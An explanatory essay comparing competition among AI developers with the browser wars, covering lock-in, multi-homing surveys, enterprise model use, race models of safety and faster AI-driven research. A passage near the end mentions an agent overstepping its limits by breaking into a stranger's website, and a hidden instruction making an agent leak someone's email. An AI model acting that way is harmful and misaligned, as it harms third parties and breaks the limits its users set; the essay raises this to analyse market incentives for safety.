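An AI company that gave its model away, as Microsoft did with Explorer, would face a growing bill for computing power and electricity. That makes it harder to destroy rivals by charging nothing.

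However, the same cost favours rich companies. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, while Anthropic and OpenAI buy much of their computing from outside suppliers. If computing costs $1 to provide and sells for $1.50, Google can serve its own users for $1, while a developer who rents the computing pays $1.50. Google can also cover losses with profits from its search business. Chan and colleagues therefore expect a few large companies to dominate AI, even if no single one does.

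The pace of progress also makes a single winner less likely. New browser features mostly arrived in yearly releases, whereas a new AI model can change the order of the leaders at any time. Researchers can also take much of the necessary knowledge with them when they change employers. Former OpenAI employees helped found Anthropic in 2021, and within a few years it was competing for first place.

### How many people use several products?

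Using several competing products at the same time is called multi-homing. Estimates of how many AI users do it vary widely, mainly because researchers have measured very different groups of people. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) recruited respondents in late 2025, largely from technology forums on Reddit. *LLMartini* (2025) reports a survey of mostly young people. *Beyond Search* (Firullo, 2026) used records of the websites people visited.

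| Source | Who was measured | Share using more than one AI product or model |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMartini* | 383 survey respondents, average age 24 | 93% |
| Awan and colleagues | 170 active users, mostly technology workers and students | 82% |
| Firullo | AI users in a study that has tracked browsing since 2025 | about 40% |
| Chan and colleagues, citing Fortune | AI users in app-tracking data, early 2026 | about 20% |

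The tracked figures are probably a better guide to ordinary users, because people who answer surveys on technology forums tend to enjoy trying new products. The app figure may be too low because it can miss people who use one product as an app and another on the web. Even so, most people seem to use only one AI product.

Having an account with a second AI assistant makes it easier to leave the first. Valet (2026), in *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, studied the six hours in October 2021 when Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp stopped working. People who already used rival services moved to them at roughly ten times the rate of people who didn't. Someone who switches social networks needs their friends to move too, which isn't true of AI assistants, but familiarity with an alternative probably helps in both cases.

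AI users do switch products. eMarketer's *Google and ChatGPT's shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports that ChatGPT was losing market share to Gemini and Claude in data up to May 2026. Google has put Gemini into its search engine, Android, Chrome and its office programs, which may explain some of Gemini's gains. But Anthropic has no operating system or popular browser to distribute Claude through, so distribution can't explain the whole shift. Chan and colleagues doubt that such placement, or Microsoft's placement of its Copilot assistant in Windows and Office, can lock people in, since anyone can open a rival's website.

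#### Habit and memory

Habit keeps some people using the same AI product, though less strongly than Explorer-only websites kept people using Explorer. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI product was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had switched to it from a competitor. Part of that gap may be selection, because people who disliked their first product had more reason to leave it.

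Stored memory makes an AI product harder to leave the more someone uses it. One participant interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because its memory already included that he was "crazy about birds" and teaching another model about himself would take too much effort. Always-on agents could make switching much harder. Someone who leaves Dots or Muse loses whatever the agent has learned about them, and has to connect their accounts to a new one and write new rules about what it may do.

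#### Businesses

Companies often try several models but rely on one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined business use of AI on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave more than 90 percent of their work to a single model. Almost all of Azure's widely used models came from OpenAI at the time, so many firms using more than one probably had only one supplier.

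Customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, looked much less settled. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so it attracts customers who want to switch.

Even there, Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model took users mainly from older versions of Sonnet. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier analysis, noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed popular although it cost more than twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro for the same amount of input and scored lower on a programming test (60 percent in its standard mode, against Gemini's 73). Its users may have valued something the test didn't measure, or they may have built their tools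 around it.

The second possibility is more worrying for competition. Chan and colleagues point out that businesses connect AI models to their data, train employees to use them and design compliance systems around a particular supplier. They think this could create lock-in "well beyond anything browser defaults ever achieved".

### What weak lock-in does to safety

Weak lock-in makes winning customers early less valuable. If half of the million customers in Anderson's example already used a rival and could switch for $10 instead of $100, all of them together would be worth $55 million instead of $100 million. A company then loses less by arriving late with a safer product, and it could lose more customers after an accident.

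But a race for customers who can always leave may never end. When Microsoft paused development for security training in 2002, Navigator had few users left, so a short delay did Explorer little harm. Such a pause would be much harder for an AI developer that may lose first place within three weeks.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. Weak lock-in should lower enmity, since a company that falls behind can win its customers back with the next release. It may also shorten leads, because a challenger that can attract customers quickly has more money to spend on catching up. Safety falls if the lead shrinks by a larger proportion than enmity does. For example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4. If both halve, safety stays at 0.4, but if enmity halves and the lead falls to 0.05, safety drops to 0.2.

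Microsoft had time to spare after beating Netscape, but it neglected Explorer's security for years. It acted sooner on its server software, whose customers could leave. A company probably needs both time to secure its products and customers who might leave if it doesn't. AI developers often lack the time, although their customers can leave.

Jo's model of browser security is more optimistic, predicting that companies invest more in security when more customers can leave. If revenue per user and the cost of security stay the same, three companies with one-fifth of users permanently loyal would each invest about 69 percent more in security than each of two companies with three-quarters permanently loyal. But the model assumes that all other users choose a product based on its security.

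### Can customers tell which product is safer?

Browser users had little chance of choosing a browser by its security, even when the differences were large. Jo found that between 2007 and 2016, Mozilla fixed flaws in Firefox about 25 days faster than other makers fixed flaws in their browsers, after allowing for factors such as how serious the flaws were. She had to combine records from three research programmes with the browsers' release notes to find this out.

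People may also mistake visible precautions for effective ones. Kim and colleagues surveyed 80 people who had used both Korean and foreign online banks. Of the 24 who preferred the Korean service, 14 said the main reason was that it felt more secure. The researchers thought it was no safer and suspected that people assume a complicated system must be hard to defraud.

In AI, visible precautions can drive customers away. Awan and colleagues asked people to rate nine reasons for choosing a product, such as speed, price and the quality of its answers. Protection against attacks wasn't on the list. The closest item was content policy, which tended to be a reason people chose Grok, xAI's assistant. Across all the products, users complained most often about false answers and content filters. Companies therefore have an incentive to make their models more reliable, but also to make them refuse less.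 Some filters are needlessly strict, so these complaints don't prove that people want a dangerous model, but a company could easily respond by weakening a filter that mattered.

Using several AI products helps people catch some faults. Some participants in *One Is Not Enough* checked one model's answers with another. One participant would paste ChatGPT's answer into Gemini, ask for supporting evidence and then take the evidence back to ChatGPT. This can expose an invented fact, but it can't show how often a hidden instruction would make an agent leak someone's email. Large businesses could pay experts to test for that, but businesses mostly pay to find faults that could hurt them. An agent that breaks into a stranger's website may still look like a good product to its owner.

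### When a lead speeds up research

A developer might also win without locking in any customers, by using its best model to build a better one. METR's November review of Anthropic suggests this may already be starting.

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of a rival that follows the same path. If AI makes research four times as fast, each developer makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in a year. The rival still reaches each stage three months after the leader, but the gap in ability is four times as large. To make its position permanent, the leader would have to use that gap before the rival caught up, for example to attract most of the available money and computing power.

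Several things could keep the gap from growing so fast. Experiments need computing power as well as ideas, and a faster researcher still has to wait for results. Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and rivals can train their own models to imitate the answers of a better one. But job changes and imitation would matter less if models did most of the research and stayed inside the company, because departing employees would take less knowledge with them and rivals wouldn't see the models' answers.

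The prize in a contest like this would be much larger than the browser market, so companies would have a stronger reason to rush. In the race model, a company with a large enough lead could also be more careful without weakening its position. But it would have to know that it was ahead. Public rankings cover only released models, so a company could have a comfortable lead and keep hurrying because it didn't know.
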